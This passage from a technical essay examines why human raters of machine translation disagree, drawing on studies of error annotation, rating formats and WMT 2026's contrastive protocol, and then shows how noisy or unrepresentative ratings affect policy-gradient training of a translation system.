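The extra marks could be real errors that WMT's raters had missed, or just the complaints of fussier people. Popov and colleagues report that the professional translators' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had found, while WMT's marks covered only 21% of the errors that the professionals had found. This suggests that the professionals found the same errors and many more. However, the 90% is inflated because the calculation counts a segment as 100% covered if WMT's raters had marked nothing in it, which must have happened often with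 an average of 0.65 errors per segment. By the same measure, an automatic error detector built on GPT-4o covered 85% of the errors that WMT's raters had found.

The severity grades are better evidence. Grade 1 covered negligible or arguable issues and accounted for only 0.33 of the professionals' 4.66 marks per segment. The in-house group marked more than seven times as many major errors as WMT's raters. Differences in taste can't easily explain that, even if the two groups drew the line between major and minor in different places. The most plausible explanation for much of the gap is that WMT's raters missed errors. Carelessness may have contributed, but the study did not test for it directly.

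Even careful raters often marked different errors. The in-house group marked 52% of the errors the professionals found, and the professionals marked 65% of the errors the in-house group found. When three in-house raters marked each segment independently, the overlap between pairs averaged 59%.

Asking the professionals for two scores produced two rankings. For accuracy, a system called Dubformer came first, Claude 3.5 second and the human translation third. For fluency, the human translation came first and Claude 3.5 fell to fifth. These are systems from 2024, so the result is no guide to how current systems compare with people. It does show that the same raters, reading the same translations, can support different winners depending on which of their scores becomes the reward. (Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was among the seven. It ranked sixth of eight for accuracy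 and third for fluency.)

Kocmi and colleagues presented ESA as a protocol that doesn't require annotators trained in MQM's categories. Popov's results are compatible with this, because a simpler protocol saves people from learning a long list of error types, but they still have to read closely enough to notice the errors.

### Taste

Disagreement between raters can measure taste only if they have read attentively. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 avid fiction readers to compare translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. For each book, two readers read the same excerpt of about 30 pages in a published English translation and a machine translation, without knowing which was which, and chose the version they would rather continue.

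The paired readers chose the same version for only 6 of the 15 books, slightly fewer than expected by chance. One reader in each pair began with the human translation and the other with the machine translation, but reading order had no significant effect on the choices. Pairs agreed more often when they later compared passages of about 300 words side by side. They made the same choice 63.7% of the time, rising to 79.5% where both thought one version was much better. Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern suggests that people can largely agree about which sentences are clumsy while disagreeing about how much those sentences spoil a book.

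The readers gave reasonable explanations in their comments. One preferred "violin" to the published translation's "fiddle" because it made more sense in the scene. Others preferred "bento containers" to "plastic containers". An editor could defend either choice in both cases.

In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers believed the version they preferred was the human one, although they identified the machine translation correctly only 17 times. They stated their preference before guessing, so they may have inferred that the better version was human. Prejudice against machines is another possible explanation, and an experiment that gave the same text different labels could distinguish the two.

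Raters also disagree about formality and politeness. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.247 for formality and 0.167 for politeness. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), evaluators marked errors in five translations of material that 33 companies had published for investors. The companies' official translations ranked last, with particularly frequent style errors. The error counts don't show whether the official translations were poor or the evaluators wanted a different style from the one the companies had approved.

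Comparing agreement by type of error tests more directly whether taste divides raters more than meaning does. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of MQM marks on WMT data from 2023. They measured agreement with F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks from both raters. If two raters mark ten errors each and four match, F1 is 0.4. Marks matched if their spans overlapped and they had the same error type. F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for "awkward" and 0.00 for register errors, such as an inappropriately informal pronoun.

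People may agree about meaning and disagree about style, but the low score for register errors could also reflect their rarity, since rare types of error tend to score low. In the same data, wrongly formatted names and currencies were even rarer and both scored 0.04, though neither is much of a matter of taste.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. "Awkward" was the second most common type of error, much more common than omissions, which scored 0.36. In Almaghout and colleagues' second set of marks, which covered 70 language pairs, register scored 0.05, while errors in dates, currencies and times scored 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22 despite being rarer. A rater can check a date against a convention and a missing phrase against the original, but has nothing similar to check whether a pronoun is too familiar.

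Grammar doesn't fit this account. It has firmer rules than style and was the third most common type of error in both sets, yet agreement on it was only 0.18 and 0.10, slightly below "awkward" each time. Raters may have noticed the same faulty phrase but disagreed about whether to call it ungrammatical or awkward, since F1 rose to 0.51 in the 2023 data when any overlapping marks counted as a match. Raters agreed more about major errors than minor ones in the 2023 data (0.45 against 0.33), but less in the larger set (0.20 against 0.27). Taste probably divides raters over style, but these figures don't show how much of the disagreement it explains.

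An instruction can settle how raters treat regional variety, which could otherwise be another matter of taste. The one clear case comes from WMT's 2025 ratings of translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, which Almaghout and colleagues examined. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions told raters to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety, and the raters did so consistently, so Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.90. For nearly all the other languages, alpha was below 0.667. Four language models received the same rule but still gave the Modern Standard translations high scores. Without the rule, some human readers might have done so too.

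### The surrounding document

In 2018, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk challenged early claims that machine translation had matched human translators. Those claims relied on ratings of isolated sentences, and raters who see only one sentence can miss errors that are obvious in the complete document. Picinini and Castilho give an example from a travel review of the Great Wall of China. Portuguese has separate words for the wall of a room, the wall around a property and the defensive wall of a city, and one system used all three for the Great Wall. A rater who saw only a sentence about "other sections of the wall" might not object to the word for a room's wall, but a rater who read the whole review would.

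In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the document changes ratings. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ESA ratings of English–Korean translations in three conditions. In the first, they saw segments alone. In the second, they saw segments within a document translated entirely by one system. In the third, the document combined segments from different systems, so names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one sentence to the next.

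The average scores were almost equal, at 85.56 for isolated segments, 86.11 for segments in coherent documents and 86.93 for segments in patchworks, although the patchworks should have scored lower. The number of errors per segment also hardly changed. It can't simply be that the translators couldn't see the inconsistency. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues showed three raters matching passages and asked which read like the work of a single consistent translator. The raters chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the time.

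Kim and colleagues conclude that the protocol is at fault. Under ESA, raters score each segment, so a rater who notices that the heroine's name suddenly changes in the third paragraph has no obvious place to record it. Besides carelessness, missed errors and legitimate differences, ratings can therefore be misleading because they leave out problems the rater noticed.

Context can change individual ratings even when the overall averages are equal. For each document and system, Kim and colleagues used the score from isolated segments to predict the score in context. The isolated scores explained 52% of the variance in the patchwork scores but only 20% in the coherent ones. One system's average fell from 86.40 for isolated segments to 82.80 in coherent documents, while another's rose from 81.45 to 85.13. Such changes could cancel out in the overall average and still give individual translations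 different rewards.

They could also be noise. Kim and colleagues argue against this because coherent documents had the highest agreement on whole-document scores but the lowest on segment scores, whereas noise should lower both. But alpha ranged only from 0.13 to 0.23 across these comparisons, and they treat the argument as supporting evidence rather than proof. The experiment also covered only one language pair, and its patchworks tested only consistency. Raters might well mark other kinds of contextual error, such as a pronoun that one system gets wrong by misreading the previous sentence.

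Seeing the original text matters less than one might expect. The four eBay translators first marked errors without the English, then again with it a week later. Their average rose from 24 errors to 29 for the 41 sentences and stayed at 43 for Microsoft's output in the second test. Picinini and Castilho judged that about 98% of the errors could be detected from the Portuguese alone. But individual counts changed more than the averages, and one translator went from 6 errors to 17. Because the version with the English always came second, that translator may have found more errors simply by reading the text again.

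### Marks already on the screen

Some annotation tools suggest errors for raters to correct, so that they don't have to search the whole text. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used GPT-4 to suggest errors in English–German translations. Professional translators removed, changed or added marks, then scored each translation. They ended up with 1.63 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without suggestions. The average score for the same translations fell from 81.8 to 76.7, so the suggestions lowered the reward by about five points.

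The suggestions may have helped raters notice real errors, or they may have made them more inclined to find fault. To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers corrupted some translations without marking the damage. One became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Raters with suggestions marked the corrupted words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. But raters without suggestions scored the corrupted version lower than the original more often, 86% of the time compared with 76%. Some of them had evidently noticed the damage but not marked it in the right place, so a missing mark doesn't always mean the rater was careless.

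Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, varied the source of the earlier marks. Professional raters revised their own marks, another rater's or those of an automatic system, without being told which. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of the original marks, with Chinese–English first and English–German second:

| Earlier marks by | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Newly added |
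|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 81.3 / 83.4 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another rater | 61.9 / 67.3 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| An automatic system | 48.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

On a second reading, a rater who had marked ten errors in a Chinese–English text would typically keep eight, change one, delete one and add three. The additions are strong evidence that professionals miss errors on a first reading, because the same person did both readings. Some additions may reflect a stricter mood the second time, but mood is unlikely to be the main cause, because it should have produced about as many deletions as additions, and deletions were much rarer.

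To find out whether raters trusted earlier marks too much, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair. For each, they chose one or two words that no human rater had marked and labelled them as a major error of a random type. Raters deleted 82.3% of these errors in Chinese–English and 70.8% in English–German, kept 12.8% and 24.8% unchanged, and altered the rest. A few raters accounted for many of the unchanged errors. The median rater kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German rater kept 78.8%. A rater who accepts that many false errors adds little to the judgement of whoever marked the text first.

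### Does higher agreement show higher quality?

Researchers who study rating methods often treat higher agreement between raters as an improvement. Zouhar and colleagues found that GPT-4's suggestions raised the correlation between two raters' scores from 0.376 to 0.533. For scores calculated from the errors the raters marked, the correlation rose from 0.327 to 0.671.

But both raters started from the same suggestions, so if each accepts most of them, their marks will agree whether or not the suggestions are right. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the marks and regard the direct scores as better evidence because raters assigned those themselves, but the raters had just read GPT-4's list of faults. They also report that a translation system built on GPT-4 came first in the assisted ratings, and warn that the method favours systems that share a model with the error detector.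 Assistance can therefore make raters both more consistent and more biased.

To avoid this problem, Riley and colleagues made sure that no rater contributed to both sides of a comparison. For example, they compared one rater's revision of their own marks with a second rater's revision of a third rater's marks. Revision raised the F1 for marked characters from 0.306 to 0.359 in Chinese–English and from 0.324 to 0.394 in English–German. It also raised agreement about which of two translations was better, or whether they were tied, from 0.526 to 0.566 in Chinese–English and from 0.572 to 0.659 in English–German. They conclude that revision improves rating quality.

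Chance overlap can account for only a small part of the rise in agreement after revision. Revision increased the number of marks by roughly a fifth to a third, and more marks overlap more often by chance, but the effect is small. Two raters who each marked a random 5% of the characters would have an F1 of about 0.05, and at 7% it would be about 0.07. Chance overlap is also a hard way to explain the improved agreement about which translation was better. Together with the evidence that people overlook errors on a first reading, this makes a good case that revision finds real errors.

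The inference works here because there is an independent reason to think that the raters converged on real errors. Agreement alone isn't enough, since two hurried raters who skim a text and mark nothing agree completely. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, raters agreed more about individual segments in the patchwork documents than in the coherent ones, with an alpha of 0.23 against 0.15. It is likelier that raters judged each segment on its own when the surrounding text was no help than that jumbling a document made its ratings better.

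Higher agreement can hide legitimate differences between raters. If a rater who dislikes informal pronouns stops marking them because colleagues don't mind them, agreement rises, but the developer loses the only evidence that some readers object.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate differences

The studies differ in which causes of disagreement they can detect:

| Study | Carelessness | Missed errors | Legitimate difference |
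|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues | No direct test | Likely, from the extra major errors | Only a hint, from the "arguable" grade |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Partly, through corrupted translations | Partly, through the same test | No |
| Riley and colleagues (2025) | Partly, through planted false errors | Yes, when raters revise their own marks | Roughly, from deletions of others' marks |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Can flag suspicious sets of ratings | No | Only a hint, from the types of error |
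| Kim and colleagues | No | Only for inconsistency within a document | No |
| Ferstler and colleagues | Partly, through reading times and comments | No | Yes, from readers' reasons |

Careless work can be hard to identify from the ratings alone. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement between two rounds of human ratings was near zero or negative. Ratings from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed much better with one round, which suggested that something was wrong with the other. But the cause could have been carelessness, poor training or a misunderstanding of the instructions. The model's ratings might also have contained the same mistakes as the round they matched more closely. Such a discrepancy is a reason to inspect the ratings before deciding whether to discard them.

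The re-annotation data give a rough estimate of how often raters legitimately disagree. Raters deleted about 10% of their own earlier marks, a baseline for changes of mind, and 21% to 25% of other people's. The excess of 11 to 14 percentage points is the share of marks that one professional made and another rejected, beyond ordinary inconsistency. Some of those marks were probably mistakes by the first rater, which would make the estimate too high. Raters also sometimes accepted marks they should have rejected, as the planted errors showed, which would make it too low. The estimate leaves out disagreements about severity.

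Another approach is to look for stable patterns in each person's judgements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the disagreement came from individual annotators' lasting tendencies and consistent alignments between annotators, rather than from random error. A similar analysis of translation ratings would need each person to rate many translations and several people to rate the same ones.

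Even a consistent rater could be repeatedly overlooking something. A translator who never marks informal pronouns as errors might approve of them or might not notice them, and the ratings would look the same in both cases. To find out which, the researchers would have to point to a pronoun and ask the translator about it.

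## How the form of the question changes the rating

A reader who gives a translation four stars may reject it when shown a better one beside it. Since the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, researchers have often assumed that people compare things more reliably than they score them. The Heidelberg group tested this assumption for translation.

### Stars and pairs

Kreutzer and colleagues took German sentences from TED talks and translated each with two systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to the talks. They kept 400 pairs of English translations that were similar in length but differed most in how closely they matched a reference translation. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time, from one to five stars, and 14 people chose between the two translations in each pair. All were university students who were fluent or native speakers of German and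 English. They saw no reference translations, because the users of a real system wouldn't have any.

To measure self-consistency, the researchers showed 200 of the single translations and 100 of the pairs twice. They split the work into five parts and never repeated an item within a part, which made it harder to answer from memory. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha:

| | Stars | Standardised stars | Pairs |
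|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Average agreement with oneself | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.509 |

The two forms of question produced almost the same agreement between raters before the star ratings were standardised. Standardising them raised agreement, and this was the only statistically significant difference in the first row. People choosing between pairs repeated their own answers more often, but individuals varied so much in both groups that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Raters found pairs slightly easier, giving them an average of 5.7 and stars 4.8 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

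Although 0.231 and 0.239 are close, they are only loosely comparable because they measure different kinds of agreement. Raters who give stars can agree simply because some sentences were translated much worse than others, whereas raters who choose between pairs can agree only about which translation of the same sentence is better, which is closer to what a policy has to learn. However, the researchers had picked pairs that probably differed in quality, which should have made choosing easier than it would be for two translations drawn at random.

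### Dropping raters or dropping translations

Kreutzer and colleagues tried to raise these low figures by discarding data. One filter removed raters who disagreed too much with their own earlier answers, leaving eight of the 16 people who gave star ratings and five of the 14 who compared pairs of translations. The other kept all the raters and removed the items on which their answers varied most, retaining at least 70% of the items.

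| Agreement between raters | Standardised stars | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.282 | 0.239 |
| Without inconsistent raters | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Without disputed items | 0.324 | 0.352 |

Star ratings score higher than pairwise comparisons after the first filter but lower after the second. In their 2020 overview, however, Kreutzer and colleagues cite only the comparison of 0.51 with 0.39, and conclude that the common belief in pairwise comparisons proved false for machine translation. That conclusion is too strong, because the advantage of star ratings depends on standardising them and then discarding half the raters, and the figure for pairwise comparisons is based on five people. Their wording also suggests that the 0.39 came from dropping disputed items, whereas in the original study it came from dropping raters.

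Those five people's average agreement with themselves was 0.73, but their agreement with one another was only 0.39. For the eight remaining star raters, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.51. The 0.73 is inflated because the filter selected people for self-consistency. Even so, one would expect raters to be individually consistent and still disagree with one another if their tastes differ, and filtering for consistency will not remove that disagreement.

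Dropping disputed items raises agreement almost automatically, so it matters which items are dropped. In examples from Kreutzer and colleagues, all 14 raters preferred "I gave my usual talk" to "I thought my usual talk". They split between two slightly clumsy sentences about Heinrich, who "has to wait for all of this" because of when he was born in one and "must wait for all this" in the other. The published average and spread for that pair match a vote of eight to six, with nobody choosing "no preference".

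The most disputed pairs that were published all contain some faulty English, so in 2018 the filter may mainly have removed choices between two imperfect translations. Better systems more often produce two good translations. Readers can split just as evenly over "PM" and "head of government", and a filter based on disagreement would remove that pair too. The remaining data would contain less evidence that a sentence has several acceptable translations.

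Raters can also disagree about star ratings because the instructions don't cover omissions. One German passage told readers to find out how they would survive, then described players who kept the habits they had learned in a game. The system translated only the first sentence, as "Find out how you would survive." Raters disagreed about this translation more than about almost any other, presumably because some judged only the English they saw and others counted the missing sentence. A rule about omissions might have settled the matter, whereas deleting the item only hides the gap in the instructions.

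### What standardising can correct

Star ratings can be standardised because each rater's scores have an average and a spread. Kreutzer and colleagues had no equivalent method for preferences, so raters' individual habits stayed in that data. Even for star ratings, standardising removes only some of the differences between raters.

In this invented example, three people rate four translations. A is neither exact nor natural, B is exact but stilted, C is natural but loose, and D is both exact and natural. Each cell shows the star rating, then the standardised rating.

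| | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Rater who values style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → −1 | 3 → −1 | 3 → −1 |
| B | 3 → +1 | 5 → +1 | 3 → −1 |
| C | 1 → −1 | 3 → −1 | 5 → +1 |
| D | 3 → +1 | 5 → +1 | 5 → +1 |

The strict rater gives every translation two stars fewer than the lenient rater, so standardising makes their ratings identical. The lenient rater and the rater who values style already have the same average and spread, so standardising doesn't bring their ratings closer together, and they still give opposite verdicts on B and C.

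Standardising can also do harm, because it assumes that the raters saw work of similar quality. Suppose two equally strict people rate two translations each. One rates a strong system's output and gives five stars and three. The other rates a weak system's output and gives three stars and one. Standardising turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so a three-star rating counts as bad from the first person but good from the second, and the two systems look equally good.

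Raw scores can mislead too. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), describing their tool for collecting ratings in *Pearmut*, point out that when software assigns work at random, a pessimistic rater may see one system more often than the others. The rater's pessimism would then lower that system's raw average. Standardising the scores could instead make poor translations look better than they are, by treating their low scores as harshness. With unbalanced assignments, a developer can't tell from the scores alone which error has occurred, so it is better to have the same people rate every translation of a document.

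Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem. If a rater gives nine translations four stars and one translation three, the average is 3.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the three-star rating becomes −3. That is far lower than the score for the strict rater's one-star rating in the table, although three stars may reflect only a mild reservation.

### Marking errors side by side

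In the Heidelberg comparison, people either scored one translation or chose between two, so both the number of translations shown and the task changed. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) separated these changes in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* by adding a format in which raters see two translations and mark the errors in both.

Professional translators who regularly use MQM judged Chinese–English and English–German news translations in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two translations was better without marking errors. The last format offered five answers, from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. The researchers paired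 systems with similar scores on an automatic metric, so these choices should have been harder than the ones at Heidelberg.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Alpha, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.36% | 16.55% | 18.55% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.92% | 11.54% | 16.15% |

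These alphas are easier to compare than the Heidelberg ones because they all measure agreement on which translation won or whether the two tied. (For the error marks, the translation with the lower penalty wins.) Choosing without marking errors produced hardly any more agreement than marking each translation separately. Agreement was highest with side-by-side marking, especially for English–German, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side format raised the experts' agreement significantly. They also collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the other ratings in 2024, so something besides the format may have changed.

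They have better evidence that raters mark the same error more consistently when they see translations side by side. If two translations both contain "arabica beans" and a rater objects to "arabica" in one, the rater should object to it in the other as well. When raters saw one translation at a time, they marked such shared errors in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the two side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. This matters for a reward because otherwise one translation could lose five points for a mistranslated noun while a nearly identical one with the same error loses none.

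Consistency also improved, to 47% and 64%, for pairs of systems whose translations never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the raters' own standards. The extra year of practice could also explain part of the improvement. A rater who is wrong about "arabica" will now make the same mistake on both translations, but the comparison between them will be fair.

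Some of the additional marks seem to be real errors that raters had overlooked. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese–English segments from one system and found many accuracy errors that raters had marked only in the side-by-side format.

The researchers excluded one Chinese–English rater, who had marked far more errors than anyone else, and this reduced the data from 377 segments to 220. But this rater's marks also became more consistent in the side-by-side format, and including them hardly changed the consistency results. The rater may have been unusually strict rather than careless, in which case the exclusion removed ratings based on a legitimate standard.

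The format often changed which translation won. Marking errors in one translation at a time gave the same result as choosing directly, either the same winner or a tie, for only 57% of the Chinese–English pairs and 54% of the English–German ones. Side-by-side marking matched the direct choice 63% of the time in both languages. Some of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, but the study can't show how many because nobody repeated a format. The format made little difference to comparisons of whole systems. All three formats favoured the same system in nine of the ten comparisons, and in the tenth the direct choice favoured the other system, though not by a statistically significant margin. Song and colleagues therefore recommend the direct choice, which costs about two-thirds as much as MQM, for anyone who only needs to rank systems.

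### Ties and forced choices

Two translations tie under MQM only if their penalties are exactly equal, which happened for about 7% of pairs when raters marked them separately. Song and colleagues think separate marking hides many real ties, because a rater may notice a shared error in one translation but miss it in the other, and so penalize one of two equally good translations more. Their consistency figures make this plausible.

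The direct choice may have the opposite fault. For one pair of English–German systems, raters answered "about the same" in 37% of their judgements. When they marked errors instead, the translations tied in 29% of cases if shown side by side and 17% if shown one at a time. Song and colleagues suspect that five answers are too few to record small differences. Translations can also receive equal penalties without being equally good. One with a wrong date and one with a wrong name both lose five points, but a reader may care much more about the date.

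If the form offers no middle answer, a rater with no preference has to pick a translation anyway. If such raters choose by flipping a coin, a single rater's answer looks like a clear preference. Three raters always produce a majority, and a quarter of the time they are unanimous. Even with 14 raters, one translation would get nine or more votes about 42% of the time. A vote of seven to seven would be just as hard to interpret, since the raters could have no preference or be evenly split between strong, opposite preferences.

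When raters can't decide but have to choose, their answers may be more misleading than coin flips. If most of them pick the version on the left, their answers will agree, and a habit will look like a shared preference. Allowing ties avoids this problem and lets raters report that they have no preference. It doesn't eliminate disagreement, though, as the eight-to-six votes at Heidelberg show.

### Several translations on one screen

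A rater can also compare translations while giving each its own score. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESA so that raters mark and score up to four translations of a document side by side.

The researchers also rewrote the instructions and tested that change separately by showing raters one translation at a time, with no others to compare it to. The old scale was a slider with brief labels. The new one moves in steps of five and describes each range. For example, 65 to 80 means a mostly natural translation that needs only light proofreading. Raters also worked through a tutorial. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.

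In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten English–Japanese translations of each document, nine by machines and one by a person. The last column of the table averages the scores of all ten.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Difference between raters | Difference from own earlier score | Errors per segment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
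| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one and produced the smallest average difference between raters' scores. The evidence for higher quality is weaker than the clear reduction in time, because raters also marked fewer errors and gave higher scores. Raters who score most translations near the top have less room to disagree, and an average difference in points, unlike alpha, does not correct for this. Seeing three translations rather than one did not bring raters closer to their own earlier scores. However, the ranking of systems from part of the data matched the full ranking slightly better, with a Kendall's tau of 0.813 compared with 0.802.

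The paper gives too little attention to the rise in scores. The same ten sets of translations scored four points higher on average when raters saw three at a time, and nearly seven points higher when they saw two. Each rater saw a given document in only one format, so some of the rise may reflect who judged which documents. Still, a developer who pooled scores from different formats could reward a translation for the screen layout. The human translation also moved from fifth place to third when raters saw three or four versions together, though the margins were small.

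Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether neighbouring translations affect a translation's score. On average, a translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. A translation's position made very little difference. These effects are much smaller than the differences between most systems, and random grouping spreads them evenly. But the neighbours are still part of the context $c$ in the formula for a rating, so in this format the score depends slightly on translations other than $y$.

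### How WMT collected ratings in 2026

WMT adopted this approach for its 2026 competition and specified a contrastive form of ESA as the rating method. WMT (2026) promised contrastive ratings with the whole document in view, and human evaluation of nearly every system, including weak ones that it might once have dropped because of their automatic scores. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the organisers' findings paper under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

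The organisers also planned to attach instructions to each text, such as a glossary to follow or a request for a formal or informal voice, and to count any failure to follow them as an error. Such instructions may settle some disputes about register, as the rule on Egyptian Arabic did for disputes about regional variety.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ratings that WMT released, which comprise 102,060 rated items from 383 people and cover 48 systems. Only 19.2% of the combinations of a segment and a system have more than one round of ratings. The other translations, about four-fifths, have a single rating, so nobody can tell from the data whether a second reader would have agreed.

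This is a reasonable way to spend money when ranking systems, because raters' individual quirks tend to average out over thousands of segments. Kanojia and colleagues checked this for their own entry, a set of translations selected from several models' output with the help of automatic metrics. The entry scored 6.4 points below a translation people had written from scratch when the same person rated both, and 5.3 points below when different people rated them. Differences in raters' leniency evidently had little effect on that comparison. A single rating is more of a problem when it serves as the reward for one translation.

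Standardising each rater's scores would be risky with ratings collected this way. WMT planned to sample weaker systems less and less as results came in, so raters who started late would see better translations than those who started early, and could have higher averages for that reason alone. Subtracting those averages would remove some of the real difference in quality between the translations.

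The amount of text each score covered also varied. Raters saw each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could contain as many as 37. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged over segments, their entry scored 75.8 and came thirteenth of 44 systems. When they averaged within each document first, which gave the spoken texts more weight, it scored 67.4 and came twentieth. Machine translations corrected by people rose from eighth place to second.

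## What inconsistent ratings do to the training of a policy

Raters' individual quirks tend to average out when WMT ranks systems over thousands of segments. Training also averages over many ratings, because each one changes the policy only slightly. Some differences between ratings cancel over many updates, but others push the policy steadily in one direction.

### From a rating to an update

Training needs the gradient of the expected reward $J$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises it fastest. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so for a single input $x$ only the translations' probabilities change:

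$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over translations that the policy itself produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

A sample is enough to estimate an average. The system draws one translation, a person gives it a rating $R$, and training takes a small step:

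$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor points in the direction that makes this translation more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The baseline $b$ is typically the running average of earlier ratings. This update rule is REINFORCE, the simplest *policy gradient* method.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

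$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

By the same argument, anything that adds an equal amount to the rating of every translation of an input drops out on average.

### Chance, leniency and taste

With the context held fixed, the rating that rater $h$ gives a translation has four parts:

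$$R = m(x,y) + \ell_h + t_h(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The first, $m(x,y)$, is the translation's mean rating in the population whose opinions the developer wants to count. The second, $\ell_h$, is the rater's leniency, which is the same for every translation. The third, $t_h(x,y)$, is the rater's taste, which is the rest of their lasting deviation from the mean, such as a dislike of "PM", and varies by translation. Leniency and taste each average to zero over the population. The last, $\varepsilon$, is chance.

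Chance averages to zero for every translation, so it leaves the expected update unchanged. It does make individual updates less reliable. If $\sigma^2(x,y)$ is the variance of the chance term, the variance of the gradient estimate rises by

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \sigma^2(x,y)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the first of two translations, and currently gives each a probability of 0.5. Their mean ratings are 0.8 and 0.6, and the baseline is 0.7. If the ratings didn't vary, the estimated gradient would be 0.05 whichever translation the system drew, because raising the probability of the first lowers that of the second by the same amount. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate still averages 0.05, but its standard deviation is 0.15. With normally distributed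 noise, about 37% of single-rating updates then make the better translation less likely. Averaging 100 ratings before each update reduces this to less than one in a thousand. Doubling the standard deviation of the ratings would quadruple the number needed for the same reliability.

Differences in raters' leniency also cancel on average if the choice of rater doesn't depend on the translation. Even a strict rater who handles all the legal texts does no lasting harm, because the baseline argument applies to each input separately. The differences don't cancel when people decide whether to rate after seeing the translation. If strict readers rate only when something annoys them, the translations that annoy them get lower ratings than the whole population of readers would have given them.

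Differences in taste act like random noise if the raters are representative of the population. If they aren't, their average taste, $\bar t_Q(x,y)$, differs between translations, and training maximises $m(x,y) + \bar t_Q(x,y)$ instead of $m(x,y)$. In the earlier example where three raters produced no winner, all three translations averaged four stars until rater 1 was counted twice. A policy trained on the ratings with rater 1 counted twice would eventually put all its probability on translation A. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make this outcome more certain.

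The training signal can depend mostly on which respondent's answer is used. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that recommend films, books and music in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. On Reddit, a request for films gets replies from 5.3 people on average, most of whom name different titles. The established training method rewards a generated list for matching one reply at a time, and the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance of the signal.

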